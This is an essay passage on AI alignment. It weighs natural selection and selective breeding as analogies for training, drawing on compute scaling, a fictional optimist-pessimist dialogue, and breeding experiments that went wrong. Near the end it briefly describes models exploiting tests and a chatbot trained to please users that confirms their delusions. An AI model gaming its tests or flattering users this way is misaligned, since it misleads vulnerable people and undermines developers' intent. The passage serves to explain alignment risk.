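Researchers who try training recipes, keep the models that score well and build on one another's successes may be a closer counterpart to natural selection than any automated loop. In this comparison, the genotype would be the architecture, data and reward, and the inner loop would be a whole training run. But researchers choose changes for reasons, combine ideas from many sources and can change a test once they see a model exploiting it. They also waste less than evolution did. Although developers often train new models from scratch, Pope points out that each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, all earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing their learning could not produce anything like a billionfold gain. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 partly by testing models trained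 with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all this tuning used as much computation as the final run.

Selective breeding is another alternative to the natural selection analogy, because breeders choose what to select for and control the environment. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, the optimist points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock as evidence that training for a trait usually produces it. The pessimist notes that hens selected for laying more eggs than others in their coop became aggressive and made their neighbours lay less, and that insects selected for small populations ate larvae instead of breeding less.

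The hens resemble the agents in Cleanup, where selection by individual score failed to produce cooperation. Scoring the group worked in Cleanup, but the insects show that a group score can also be raised in unwanted ways. The optimist accepts these examples but argues that careful designers could have predicted them. Developers can also supervise a model on billions of examples, while the only feedback in evolution is which genes spread.

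Recent versions of the breeding argument rely more on this difference. A breeder must wait for a useful variation, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight after each batch of examples. It can also teach a language model complex concepts, such as human welfare, that selection could hardly encode in a genome. Developers would then choose the target, as a breeder does, and change the model as finely as learning changes a brain. But a model that understands what its developers want may not act on it, and the reward may favour other behaviour. For example, training a chatbot to please its users can teach it to confirm their delusions.
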